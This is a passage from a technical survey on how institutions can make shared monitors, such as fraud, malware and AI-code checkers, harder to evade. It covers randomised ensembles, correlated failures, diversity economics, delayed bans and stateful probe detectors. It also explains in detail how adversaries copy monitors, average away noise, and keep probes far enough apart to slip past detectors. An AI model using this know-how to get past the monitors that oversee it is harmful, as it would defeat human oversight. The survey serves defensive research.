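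Even the best randomisation policy can leave a targeted adversary with a high success rate. The model assumes that an evasion built for monitor A always passes A and passes monitor B with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If each monitor is equally likely to be used, the evasion gets through with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 98% if the monitors disagree on 4% of inputs. Two accurate monitors agree on most inputs, so choosing between them at random rarely changes the outcome. The 98% figure is only a rough guide, because the model assumes that the monitors disagree about evasions as often as about ordinary inputs.

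Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, replace that assumption with a direct measure of overlap. Let *η*₁ and *η*₂ be the shares of inputs on which an adversary can fool each of two classifiers. Let *s* be the share on which the adversary can fool either one but no single change fools both. Randomising beats the better classifier only if *s* is greater than the difference between *η*₁ and *η*₂. Equal odds are then best, and the adversary's success rate is:

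(*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *s*) / 2

If the adversary can fool each classifier on 40% of inputs, the mixture lowers this to 35% when *s* is 10%, and to 20% when *s* is 40%, its highest possible value. Mixing two equally weak classifiers can therefore at most halve the adversary's success rate, and mixing *M* of them can at most divide it by *M*. Mixing two classifiers cannot help if one is more than twice as easy to fool as the other. With three classifiers, the best policy can also use unequal odds, such as a half, a quarter and a quarter.

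These results compare a mixture with the classifiers it contains. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* notes that the literature has reached conflicting conclusions about whether randomising helps, and works out when a mixture beats its own members. A single monitor outside the mixture might still do better. In the two-monitor game, an institution that runs both A and B and flags anything either one flags would stop *a* and *b* every time. If A and B each wrongly flag a different 1% of honest inputs, this combined monitor has a false alarm rate of 2%, while the coin toss keeps it at 1%. A coin toss makes most sense for an institution that cannot tolerate the extra false alarms or lacks the computing power to run both monitors.

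### Averaging the answers

A randomised monitor still has to be right most of the time, which makes it easier to copy. If two monitors are each wrong on 1% of inputs, they disagree on at most 2%, because at least one is wrong whenever they disagree. Vorobeychik and Li proved that when a fair coin flip chooses between two monitors for each input, the best copy mispredicts the verdict at half the rate at which they disagree, or at most 1% in this example. For mixtures of any number of monitors, they showed that an adversary can efficiently build a copy whose error approaches at most twice the error rate of the least accurate monitor. The adversary cannot predict which monitor will be chosen, but can learn which inputs pass all of them.

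An institution could also add noise to a single monitor by reversing a random share of its verdicts. As with accidental errors, the adversary can repeat each probe and take the majority verdict. The search for the weights of the three-feature monitor took 29 probes without noise. If the monitor reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, the same search would go as follows:

| Times each input is sent | Majority verdict wrong | Total probes | All 29 verdicts right |
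|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 87 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 145 | 78% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 261 | 97% |

The noise makes the search about nine times as long, which matters if probes are expensive. But the monitor would also flag 10% of harmless inputs, far more than most institutions could accept. If it reversed a more tolerable 0.1% of its verdicts, the adversary would complete the search without repeating any input 97% of the time. If it reversed 40%, the adversary would have to send each input about 130 times for a 1% error rate, but honest users could not rely on the monitor either.

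The defender can block simple repetition by computing the noise from the input with a secret key, so that the same message always gets the same verdict. The adversary can still get a new draw of the noise by changing a detail that doesn't matter, such as adding a space. If each institution uses its own key, the adversary can also send the same message to nine institutions that share a monitor and take the majority of their verdicts.

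Noise does less harm if it affects only inputs near the boundary, where the adversary searches. Suppose the three-feature monitor picks its threshold uniformly at random between 4 and 6 instead of always using 5. To pass every time, the adversary now has to lower *a* from 2 to one-third instead of two-thirds, a reduction of 1.67 rather than 1.33. But the monitor also flags some harmless inputs that score between 4 and 5 and lets through some harmful ones that score between 5 and 6.

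A random threshold can also reveal more about an input's score than a fixed one. If the threshold is fixed at 5, a verdict on an input that scores 5.5 shows only that the score is above 5. With the random threshold, the monitor flags that input 75% of the time. An adversary who sends it often enough can estimate that rate and work out the score. Telling 75% from 70% takes a few hundred repetitions, so this is worthwhile only where the adversary can easily send that many probes.

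### Tests on images

Pinot and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They hardened one classifier by adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images with the correct labels, and trained a second on attacks against the first. Their mixture chose between the two at random for each input, using the hardened classifier with 80% probability and the second with 20%. Under an attack that took both classifiers and these probabilities into account, the mixture was right on 55% of images and the hardened classifier alone on 42%. Without an attack, the mixture was right on 80% and the hardened classifier on 83%.

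The improvement disappeared under a better attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the original attack was flawed because it averaged the directions that would fool each of the two classifiers. Suppose lowering feature *a* by 1 fools monitor A, lowering *b* by 1 fools monitor B, and the adversary can change the features by at most 1 in total. Averaging the two directions lowers each feature by a half and may fool neither monitor. Lowering just one feature by 1 would succeed half the time if a fair coin chose the monitor.

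Their attack works through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't make the mixture more accurate. A mixture built with Pinot and colleagues' method was 61.1% accurate under the old attack but 40.7% accurate under the new one, below the 45.7% of the hardened classifier alone. The same reversal occurred with five types of network and on four sets of images. When they varied the odds of using each classifier in one such mixture, accuracy under the new attack was highest when the defender always used the hardened one.

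The overlap condition helps explain the failure. An adversary could fool the added classifier on essentially every image, and the hardened one on about 54%. Randomising could therefore help only if no single change fooled both classifiers on more than 46% of images. Earlier randomised defences had also failed once researchers designed adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. A mixture's reported robustness covers only the attacks that someone has tried.

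In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag built a stronger mixture by training each new classifier against attacks on the whole mixture, while making sure that it did not become too weak itself. They tested it with a version of their own attack:

| Type of network | Classifiers in the mixture | Accuracy under attack, one classifier | Accuracy under attack, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 42.0% | 47.4% |
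| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.2% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.7% | 52.1% |

Accuracy without an attack also rose slightly, so mixing doesn't always reduce it. Most of the gain under attack did not require the new training method. A mixture of ordinary hardened classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights reached 45.8%, 49.6% and 51.4%.

Randomness may not explain the rest. Ensembles that combined the outputs of four classifiers for every image, with no random draw, were about equally robust but needed four times as much computation per image. In these tests, the practical advantage of drawing one classifier at random was that it used less computation.

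The figures are also based on a single attempt per image. If four of five equally likely classifiers label an attacked image correctly, the mixture's accuracy on that image is 80%. An adversary who could submit it five times, with a classifier drawn at random each time, would succeed at least once with probability 67%.

### Tests on spam and malware

Experiments on spam and malware are closer to what real monitors do. Vorobeychik and Li trained spam filters on Enron emails. They split the features into two groups, trained one filter on each, and tossed a fair coin to choose between them. This made an adversary's copies considerably less accurate when the filters had been trained on few emails. The advantage faded as the training data grew, because both filters became more accurate and so more alike. A coin toss would therefore probably help least for a vendor with data from many customers.

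Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, randomise both sides during training. The defender draws the classifier's weights from one distribution, and the simulated attacker draws its changes from another. They report a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than other hardened classifiers on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, including under attacks they had not planned for. This is more encouraging than the image results, but part of the improvement may come from training against varied attacks.

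Another defence blanks out a random selection of input features to try to remove whatever the adversary changed. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out a flaw in a version for malware detection. Each feature is 1 if a file has some property and 0 if it doesn't, and blanking sets the feature to 0, so it has no effect on features that are already 0. They suggest recoding the two values as 1 and −1, so that blanking always changes the feature. They also warn that defences that obscure features can make a classifier noticeably less accurate on untampered inputs.

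### False alarms and unequal treatment

Choosing between two monitors with a fair coin flip gives an error rate equal to the average of theirs. If monitor A wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate payments and monitor B wrongly flags 0.3%, the mixture flags 0.2%. That is 1,000 more false alarms per million legitimate payments than A alone would cause, and the institution must handle them even when no one is attacking.

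Randomising also means that two identical inputs can get different verdicts. A customer's payment might fail while a neighbour's identical payment succeeds, and the only truthful explanation would be chance. Honest customers can retry a failed payment, but fraudsters can too. Where a verdict has serious consequences, as when a university accuses a student of using AI, an institution would struggle to defend deciding it partly by chance.

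On the other hand, randomising helps honest people whom a shared monitor would reject everywhere. If A wrongly flags a person's payments and B does not, ten institutions that use A will all turn that person away. If each institution instead tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, all ten will turn the person away only about once in a thousand cases. Randomising also spreads false alarms over more people.

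Institutions can reduce the unfairness by randomising who gets checked more closely instead of who gets rejected. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) separates what a model learns from the decision about how to act on it, and randomises only that decision, within the institution's operational limits. For example, a bank could ask for extra confirmation on a random 5% of the payments its monitor accepts. An honest customer would occasionally lose a minute, while a fraudster making 20 payments would have a 64% chance of facing at least one check. If the check exposes the fraud, the bank can close the account and stop the remaining payments.

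## Varied monitors in theory and in tests

Defences based on variety, such as choosing between monitors at random, help only if the monitors make different mistakes. An institution can run several monitors on each input and flag the input if any monitor does, so that it misses fewer harmful inputs. Alternatively, institutions can each run a different monitor. Each institution then misses as many harmful inputs as before, but an evasion that works at one may fail at another.

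### Variety within and between institutions

Suppose a hundred institutions can choose between the monitors A and B from the coin-toss example, and the adversary has a third evasion, *c*, that gets past both. The table shows how many institutions each evasion works at.

| Arrangement | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All run A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Half run A, half run B | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| All run both | 0 | 0 | 100 |

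If every institution runs both monitors, all hundred institutions still share one boundary, so an adversary who finds *c* gets past every one. Both varied arrangements depend on evasions like *c* being rare.

Variety between institutions can help an adversary who needs only one success. A money launderer, for example, may need an account at only one bank. If twenty banks share a monitor that misses 5% of launderers, 5% of launderers get an account. If the banks use twenty monitors that each miss 5% independently, 64% of launderers who try every bank get at least one account. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found a similar effect in a model of hiring and college admissions. Sending many applications helps an applicant much more when each institution judges separately than when all use one algorithm.

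### The arithmetic of shared misses

Separately built monitors tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose a tenth of harmful inputs are hard, and each monitor misses half of those, independently of the other monitors, and catches everything else. Each monitor then misses 5% of harmful inputs. Two monitors both miss a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2.5% of all harmful inputs. If their misses were unrelated across all harmful inputs, they would both miss only 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. An adversary who sends only hard inputs gets past both monitors 25% of the time.

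| Monitors | All miss, if misses were unrelated | All miss, with a hard tenth | All miss, hard inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.31% | 3.1% |

Each extra monitor only doubles the average number of hard inputs the adversary has to try, from two with one monitor to 32 with five. An institution that assumed the monitors were independent would expect each extra monitor to multiply the number by twenty.

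Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from the study of software failures that separates the two parts of this. Ghanem applies it to a model that writes code and another that checks it. For two monitors, let *m*₁(*x*) and *m*₂(*x*) be the probabilities that each misses input *x*. If chance decides separately for each monitor once the input is fixed, then:

P(both miss) = E[*m*₁] E[*m*₂] + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂)

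The first term is the 0.25% that independence predicts. The covariance measures how far inputs that are hard for one monitor are also hard for the other, and here it adds 2.25%. It would be negative if each monitor missed half the inputs in a different tenth, because they would then never both miss the same input. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can, in principle, do better than independence.

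The same arithmetic limits the benefit of using different monitors at different institutions. Any input that the first monitor misses is a hard one, so a second monitor misses it half the time, rather than the 5% its overall error rate suggests. In the earlier example, the adversary's search was unprofitable because there were twenty unrelated boundaries, each shared by only five institutions. If the same tenth of inputs is hard for all twenty monitors, an evasion found on one works at about 52 of the hundred institutions. At 2,000 per institution, the adversary gains about 105,000 from a search that costs 50,000.

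An institution with three monitors could avoid the extra false alarms by flagging only inputs that at least two of them flag. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest inputs, independently of the others, flagging every input that any monitor flags gives a false alarm rate of about 3%, while a majority vote gives 0.03%. But at least two of the three monitors miss a hard input half the time, so a majority vote misses 5% of harmful inputs, the same as one monitor alone.

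### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem with multi-version programming, which aims to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

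Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas the researchers' formula for independent failures gives about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The students' shared training doesn't explain this well, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

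The faults show that programs can share a mistake without always failing on the same inputs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. Two students forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a line. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which the other failed. Monitors with the same weakness may therefore still catch some of each other's misses, depending on how the rest of each monitor works.

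Supporters of multi-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these supporters of making inaccurate statements about it. The two researchers had originally rejected independence only for this one problem and had said explicitly that multi-version programming might still be useful.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language often made no difference.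 Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. However, 27 of the 48 programs were already faultless, and 10,296 groups included at least two of these, which guaranteed a correct majority. Of the remaining 7,000 groups, which could avoid failure only if their programs failed on different inputs, 22% never failed.

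Good tests of whether monitors fail independently need a great deal of data. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. Testing is also difficult at much higher failure rates. If three monitors each miss 1% of harmful inputs and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same input about once in a million. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, an institution would need to test about three million harmful inputs without a single joint miss.

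### Combining antivirus engines

Antivirus software offers more direct evidence, because anyone can run many companies' products on the same file. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) submitted 1,599 malicious files to 32 engines daily for about a month. Decoy computers had collected the files over about six months in 2008. The best engine missed the malware in 0.027% of its checks. When the researchers paired engines and counted a file as caught if either one flagged it, 163 of the 496 pairs did better than the best single engine, and 91 missed nothing.

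The benefit depended on the quality of the engines. Gashi and colleagues identified 14 strong engines, which each missed less than 0.6% of the checks, and six weak ones, which missed between 23% and 98%.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Missed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong engines | 91 | 46 |
| One strong and one weak | 84 | 11 |
| Two weak engines | 15 | 0 |

Every pair of weak engines still missed at least 9% of the checks, and nearly all pairs missed more than 10%, so combining different engines compensated poorly for their low quality.

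In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) removed the six weak engines and tried larger groups of the other 26. The share of groups that missed nothing was 25% for pairs, 52% for threes, 73% for fours and 87% for fives. Only groups of 15 or more always caught everything, because at least one file got past 14 engines on the same day. If the engines had missed files independently, and each had missed 10% of them (far more than most did), the chance of any file in the study getting past 14 engines on the same day would have been about 0.1%.

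Even if the 1,599 files were unrelated, a perfect record on them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.19%. The evidence is weaker than that because 1,054 of the files belonged to only 81 families. The researchers tested only the part of each product that recognises known malware, and they used no harmless files, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms the combinations would cause. The scanning service also sent poorly detected files to the antivirus companies, which may have made the engines more alike during the month.

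A later and much larger study, *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024), examined scan results for 635,000 malicious files submitted between 2020 and 2023. The results look much like the example with a hard tenth. On average, 77% of engines flagged a file from the Dridex family, but only 39% flagged one from the sLoad family, which made up more than 3% of the collection. Haq and colleagues also simulated adding engines in random order and judged three to seven to be the best number, because further engines caught little more.

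For 1,500 recent files, the average share of engines that flagged a file rose only from 64% to almost 69% in the first 30 days and then barely changed. Combining engines can shorten the wait for detection, because the institution needs only the fastest company to recognise a new file, but it doesn't help with files that almost no company ever recognises.

These studies measured misses on malware that was already in circulation. A customer of Scan4You could keep altering a file until none of about 30 products flagged it, and the miss rate on such files would be far higher. The figures therefore measure how much combining products helps against criminals who haven't tested their files on all of them.

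### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers can try to build in variety deliberately. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests on images, however, mixtures of models trained to differ did only slightly better under an adaptive attack than mixtures whose models differed by chance.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* studies what is possible in principle when several models learn from one dataset. Its main negative result concerns information missing from the data. Suppose one kind of fraud makes up 1 in 10,000 payments, and several vendors train on the same 10,000 payments. There is about a 37% chance that the data contain no example of this fraud. In that case, nothing in the data distinguishes it from honest payments, and every vendor's model may miss it, however many vendors there are.

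More data solves this problem, but slowly. The vendors need about 46,000 payments to lower the probability of having no example to 1%, and about 69,000 to lower it to 0.1%. More generally, the paper proves that lowering the probability of a joint failure on a particular input to *γ* can require log(1/*γ*) times as much data as ordinary accuracy does, up to a constant factor.

Splitting the data doesn't get around this limit. If two vendors divide 20,000 payments between them, the probability that both halves lack an example is 37% of 37%, or about 14%, the same as the probability that the whole dataset lacks one. Splitting does help with mistakes caused by chance variation in the sample. If three models are trained on separate datasets of the same size, and each misses a given input 20% of the time because of such variation, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time.

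The trade-off is that each model gets less data when the total is fixed. The paper uses an earlier result to show that two models, each trained on half the data, can have a lower joint error than the guaranteed error of a single model trained on all of it. This result applies when some rule available to the models fits the data perfectly. Without that condition, the joint error of two models with an average error of 5% can range from 0.25% to 5%. The 2.5% in the example with a hard tenth is near the middle of that range.

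Models can also differ when developers train them on identical data with different random choices. The paper calls a learning method pointwise replicable if, with its random choices held fixed, it would give the same verdict on an input when trained on a different sample, except with probability at most *ρ*. If one run gets the input wrong with probability *q*, below one half, then for at least 1 − √*ρ* of possible samples the probability that *k* runs all get it wrong is at most:

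(2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*

With *q* = 5% and *ρ* = 1%, this is 20% for one run and 0.8% for three, and the guarantee holds for at least 90% of samples. Stability produces variety because, if a verdict hardly depends on the sample, most of the remaining errors come from the random choices, which can be redrawn for each model. Such stability takes a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with 1/*ρ*². The paper recommends separate data as the more practical method unless the developer needs stability for another reason.

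All these guarantees apply only to an input fixed before training. An adversary searches after training and can choose the inputs on which the models happen to fail together. A joint failure rate of 0.8% per input would still leave many usable evasions among a million candidates.

### What is worth varying

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared several kinds of variety within one experiment. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers then combined programs by majority vote and calculated how much of the improvement expected from independent failures actually occurred:

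effectiveness = (actual improvement) / (improvement if failures were independent)

| What differs among the programs | Three programs, same | Three programs, different | Five programs, same | Five programs, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, but even varied groups achieved less than half of the possible improvement. Results depended heavily on which models were paired. The pair whose failures were least alike reached 0.69 with five programs, while one pair of weak models did worse than its members did alone. No pair beat the best single model, which was right on 98% of the problems for which its programs passed an initial check. An institution that already has the best available monitor could therefore make its verdicts worse by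 giving weaker monitors a vote.

In this experiment, stronger models failed in less similar ways, but Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found the opposite on exam questions. The tasks differ, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of the time. An institution currently can't tell from the quality of two models whether they will fail together.

The evidence on monitors themselves is less tidy, and the results don't share a common scale:

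| What differs | Effect on joint failures |
|---|---|
| Threshold | None, since the stricter monitor's misses are all misses of the other one too |
| Training data | Usually fewer in Bommasani and colleagues' tests, but the difference shrank as the datasets grew |
| Features | Copying became harder in Vorobeychik and Li's spam tests, but this advantage also faded with more data |
| Model family | Fewer in Nogueira and colleagues' programs, though far from independent |
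| Evidence seen | Probably fewer, though none of these experiments isolates the effect |

Differences in the evidence that monitors examine may matter most when they force the adversary to solve a second problem. If one monitor inspects a file and another watches the program run, the adversary has to disguise both the file and the program's behaviour. If both monitors inspect the file, the adversary only has to disguise the file, even if the monitors' makers used different models.

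Monitors from different vendors may still have similar weaknesses. Ghanem points out that vendors can share base models, and that they often train on overlapping public data and use the same tests. In one analysis that Ghanem cites, nine language models wrote about 331,000 C programs and made broadly the same errors. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. Ghanem recommends measuring how often each pair of monitors fails together, and measuring again after every update. Fixed rules and formal checks don't learn from the same data, so they are less likely to miss the same problems as a model, but each covers only the problems its designers anticipated.

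### Who would pay for variety

The argument that common software is dangerous predates modern AI monitors. Ghanem recounts that Geer and colleagues made it about operating systems in 2003, arguing that a single flaw exposes every computer that runs the same system. Variety also has drawbacks, mainly within a single company. A company with three operating systems has to maintain and patch all three, and an intruder who needs only one way in can choose the weakest. If three companies each standardise on a different system, each has only one to maintain, and a flaw in one system doesn't expose the other two companies.

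Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring helps explain why institutions might still choose the same system. Two firms each hire one applicant. A shared algorithm ranks applicants more accurately than either firm's own judgement, so each firm can be better off using it. But if both use it, the second firm to hire has to take the next name on the same list, with the same errors. If the firms judge separately, the second gets a fresh opinion, and together they may hire better people. Peng and Garg extend the model to many firms. When large errors of judgement are rare enough, firms that judge separately come close to hiring exactly the best applicants as the number of firms grows, even though each firm's judgement is noisy. Applicants who get jobs are, on average, more likely to get their first choice under the shared algorithm, so firms and applicants can disagree about which arrangement is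 better.

An institution's choice of monitor also changes how profitable it is to attack the others. In the earlier example, a hundred institutions share one boundary, a search costs the adversary 50,000, and each institution loses 2,000. If a monitor of its own would cost an institution 2,500 more, no institution would switch alone, because it would spend 2,500 to save 2,000. Yet if 75 of them switched to unrelated monitors, the adversary could no longer profit from attacking the remaining 25. The 75 would spend 187,500 in total, and the hundred institutions together would avoid losses of 200,000.

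The 25 that kept the common monitor would get most of the benefit. Together they would save 50,000 without spending anything, while each of the other 75 would end up 500 worse off. If each of the 25 contributed 1,500, the 75 would break even and the 25 would still gain 500 each. Competing firms might struggle to agree on this, since each would prefer to be among the 25.

A vendor could provide variety more cheaply by running five models with 20 customers on each. It would need only four extra models, and the adversary would lose 10,000 on each search if evasions didn't transfer. But if the vendor trained all five on the same data, they would probably have trouble with the same inputs. If an evasion found on one model works on each of the others half the time, it works for 60 customers on average, and the adversary makes 70,000. Customers would have no reason to pay extra without evidence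 that the models fail on different inputs.

Some industries pay for variety in safety equipment. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap controls used two different programs and disconnected if the results differed too much, because the crew could fly and land safely without them. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. In both cases, one operator paid for both programs, benefited from the protection, and had a safe response to disagreement. A bank can similarly hold a suspicious payment for review when its two monitors disagree, provided that this doesn't happen so often that the reviewers fall behind.

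## Withholding answers, spotting probes and repairing monitors quickly

Institutions that share a monitor can keep using it and still make it harder to evade. They can reveal less to adversaries, check the inputs they receive for signs that someone is probing the monitor, and repair it soon after someone finds a way to evade it. Sharing the monitor weakens some of these defences and strengthens others.

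### Hiding scores and reasons

Making a model's scores slightly less precise does little to prevent copying. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues copied commercial models from their scores and found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places, as BigML already did, had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from verdicts alone. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding to two decimals did not hinder the copying of neural networks. When the networks returned only zeros and ones, the copies were still over 80% accurate in most cases.

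Companies hide scores anyway, because an adversary who sees only verdicts needs many more probes. According to *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), OpenAI returned only the top 2% of the probabilities its language models computed, and AI21 returned only the top 0.03%. When institutions share a monitor, hiding scores works only if all of them do it.

A defender can also give misleading answers. Some methods distort the scores but leave the verdict unchanged, and *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) points out that these fail against an adversary who uses only the verdict. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) argues that reversing a fixed share of verdicts doesn't prevent extraction either. The attack in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) still worked when the model reversed 10% of its answers, and the reversals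 made the model less accurate for everyone else.

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) proposes giving wrong answers only to inputs unlike the training data, because adversaries trying to copy a model often send such inputs. This may suit a company protecting a commercial model, but a bank that used it to screen payments would give wrong verdicts to honest customers who make unusual payments.

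### Delaying the response

Online games provide some of the best-documented examples of delay. Riot Games, which makes Valorant and League of Legends, runs an anti-cheat system called Vanguard on players' computers. Chavez explains in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that Riot often detects a cheater at once but waits before banning the account. If bans were immediate, a cheat developer could change one part of the program, open a new account, see whether a ban followed, and repeat until the program no longer triggered one. Koskinas writes in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* that blocking a cheat outright has the same drawback, because the developer can test against the block. Riot also says it makes bans look arbitrary to hide its methods.

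A developer can still test several versions of a cheat on separate accounts and wait to see which accounts Riot bans, so delaying bans works best when each test depends on the result of the last one.

While bans are delayed, honest players lose games to cheaters whom Riot has already identified. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the defender can write new rules. Suppose cheating does 1,000 units of harm a day when no rule detects it. With instant bans, a new rule stops all the harm, but cheat developers get round it in 5 days. With delayed bans, the rule lasts 60 days, but cheaters still do 300 units of harm a day before their bans take effect.

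| Time to write the next rule | Average daily harm, instant bans | Average daily harm, delayed bans |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 800 | 475 |
| 2 days | 286 | 323 |

In this example, delay helps a defender who takes 20 days to write a rule and slightly hurts one who takes two.

### What secrecy costs honest users

If a secret monitor flags someone by mistake, that person may never learn why. Chavez reports that Vanguard banned over 3.6 million Valorant accounts for cheating in four years, and that Riot eventually reverses 4% of cheating bans because someone had stolen the account. If that rate held throughout, about 144,000 owners temporarily lost their accounts because of a thief's actions.

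Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev: Vanguard x LoL Retrospective*, concedes that Vanguard is almost completely opaque and does not always offer an explanation. The article puts mistaken bans in League of Legends, not counting stolen accounts, at fewer than 1 in 10,000. That figure counts only the mistakes Riot accepted, so a wrongly banned player who failed to persuade Riot would count as a cheater. Losing a game account is also a minor harm compared with losing a bank account or being accused of academic misconduct.

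Secrecy also keeps out people who would test the monitor and report its flaws. Skylight found the weakness in Cylance's antivirus software because it could obtain the product and read its scores. If nobody outside the vendor is allowed to test a monitor, customers have to rely on the vendor's assurances, while a criminal who breaks the rules may know more about its flaws than the customers do.

Institutions can reduce both problems without publishing scores. They could explain a verdict to anyone who appeals and proves their identity. An honest customer needs to do this once, but an adversary with thousands of probes would need many identities. Vendors could give independent testers access under contract. Riot decided to restore the ranking points players had lost to cheaters.

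### Looking for near-duplicates

An attacker's search usually involves many slightly different versions of one input, so a defender who stores past inputs can look for them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that does this for images. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. The detector stores these numbers for each account and compares every new image with the 50 most similar ones from the same account. If the average distance is too small, it reports an attack, and the institution can ban the account.

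Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images. The two standard attacks they tested still succeeded every time, but the first triggered 288 detections on average and the second 6,377. If the adversary lost an account worth 5 at each detection, a single evasion would cost 1,440 with the first attack and 31,885 with the second. They also suggested waiting for a random number of further probes before banning an account, so that the adversary cannot tell which probe was detected. Their detector cannot catch someone who develops an evasion on a surrogate model and sends only the finished version.

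An adversary with enough accounts can carry on after each ban. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore stores hashes of images from all accounts together. It rounds an image's pixel values and computes a code, called a hash, for each short stretch of pixels. Identical stretches get the same hash, which doesn't reveal their content. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes per image and flags the image if more than 25 match those of an earlier one.

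Blacklight detected every attack in the tests, mostly within two to seven probes, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When it refused to answer flagged probes, no attack succeeded within 100,000 probes. On the same set of small photographs, persistent attackers got past Chen and colleagues' detector 78–100% of the time.

The same idea can also catch some attempts to copy a model, because some extraction methods also send slight variations on earlier probes (*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2023).

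### Learning what the detector accepts

Miller and colleagues argue that an adversary may know a classifier well but is less likely to know the detector that runs beside it. But an adversary can probe the detector too. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used a detector's refusals to learn how different two probes had to be to avoid a match. They then adapted existing attacks to keep their probes that far apart.

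The researchers tested six adapted attacks on four detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. For each combination of detector and dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. Three of the attacks always succeeded against a detector designed for malware on industrial devices. However, the researchers changed a numerical representation of each program, and changing a real program's code as freely could stop the program from working. Against Chen and colleagues' account bans, the standard attacks needed only 2 to 21 accounts on average, including those used to find out how the detector worked.

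Making Blacklight stricter with a higher similarity threshold raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The detectors forced attackers to send extra probes, which cost $1 to $18 at the prices of commercial services.

An adversary would learn less from a detector that logged suspicious probes without refusing them. But the monitor would keep answering those probes until the institution acted, so the institution would have to decide whether the refusals or the monitor's answers were more harmful.

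### Judging many inputs together

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that these detectors are weak because they compare each new input with individual earlier ones. Honest inputs can be very similar by chance, and an adaptive attack can evade the detectors just by keeping each pair of probes far enough apart. The paper proposes analysing the whole history of inputs instead.

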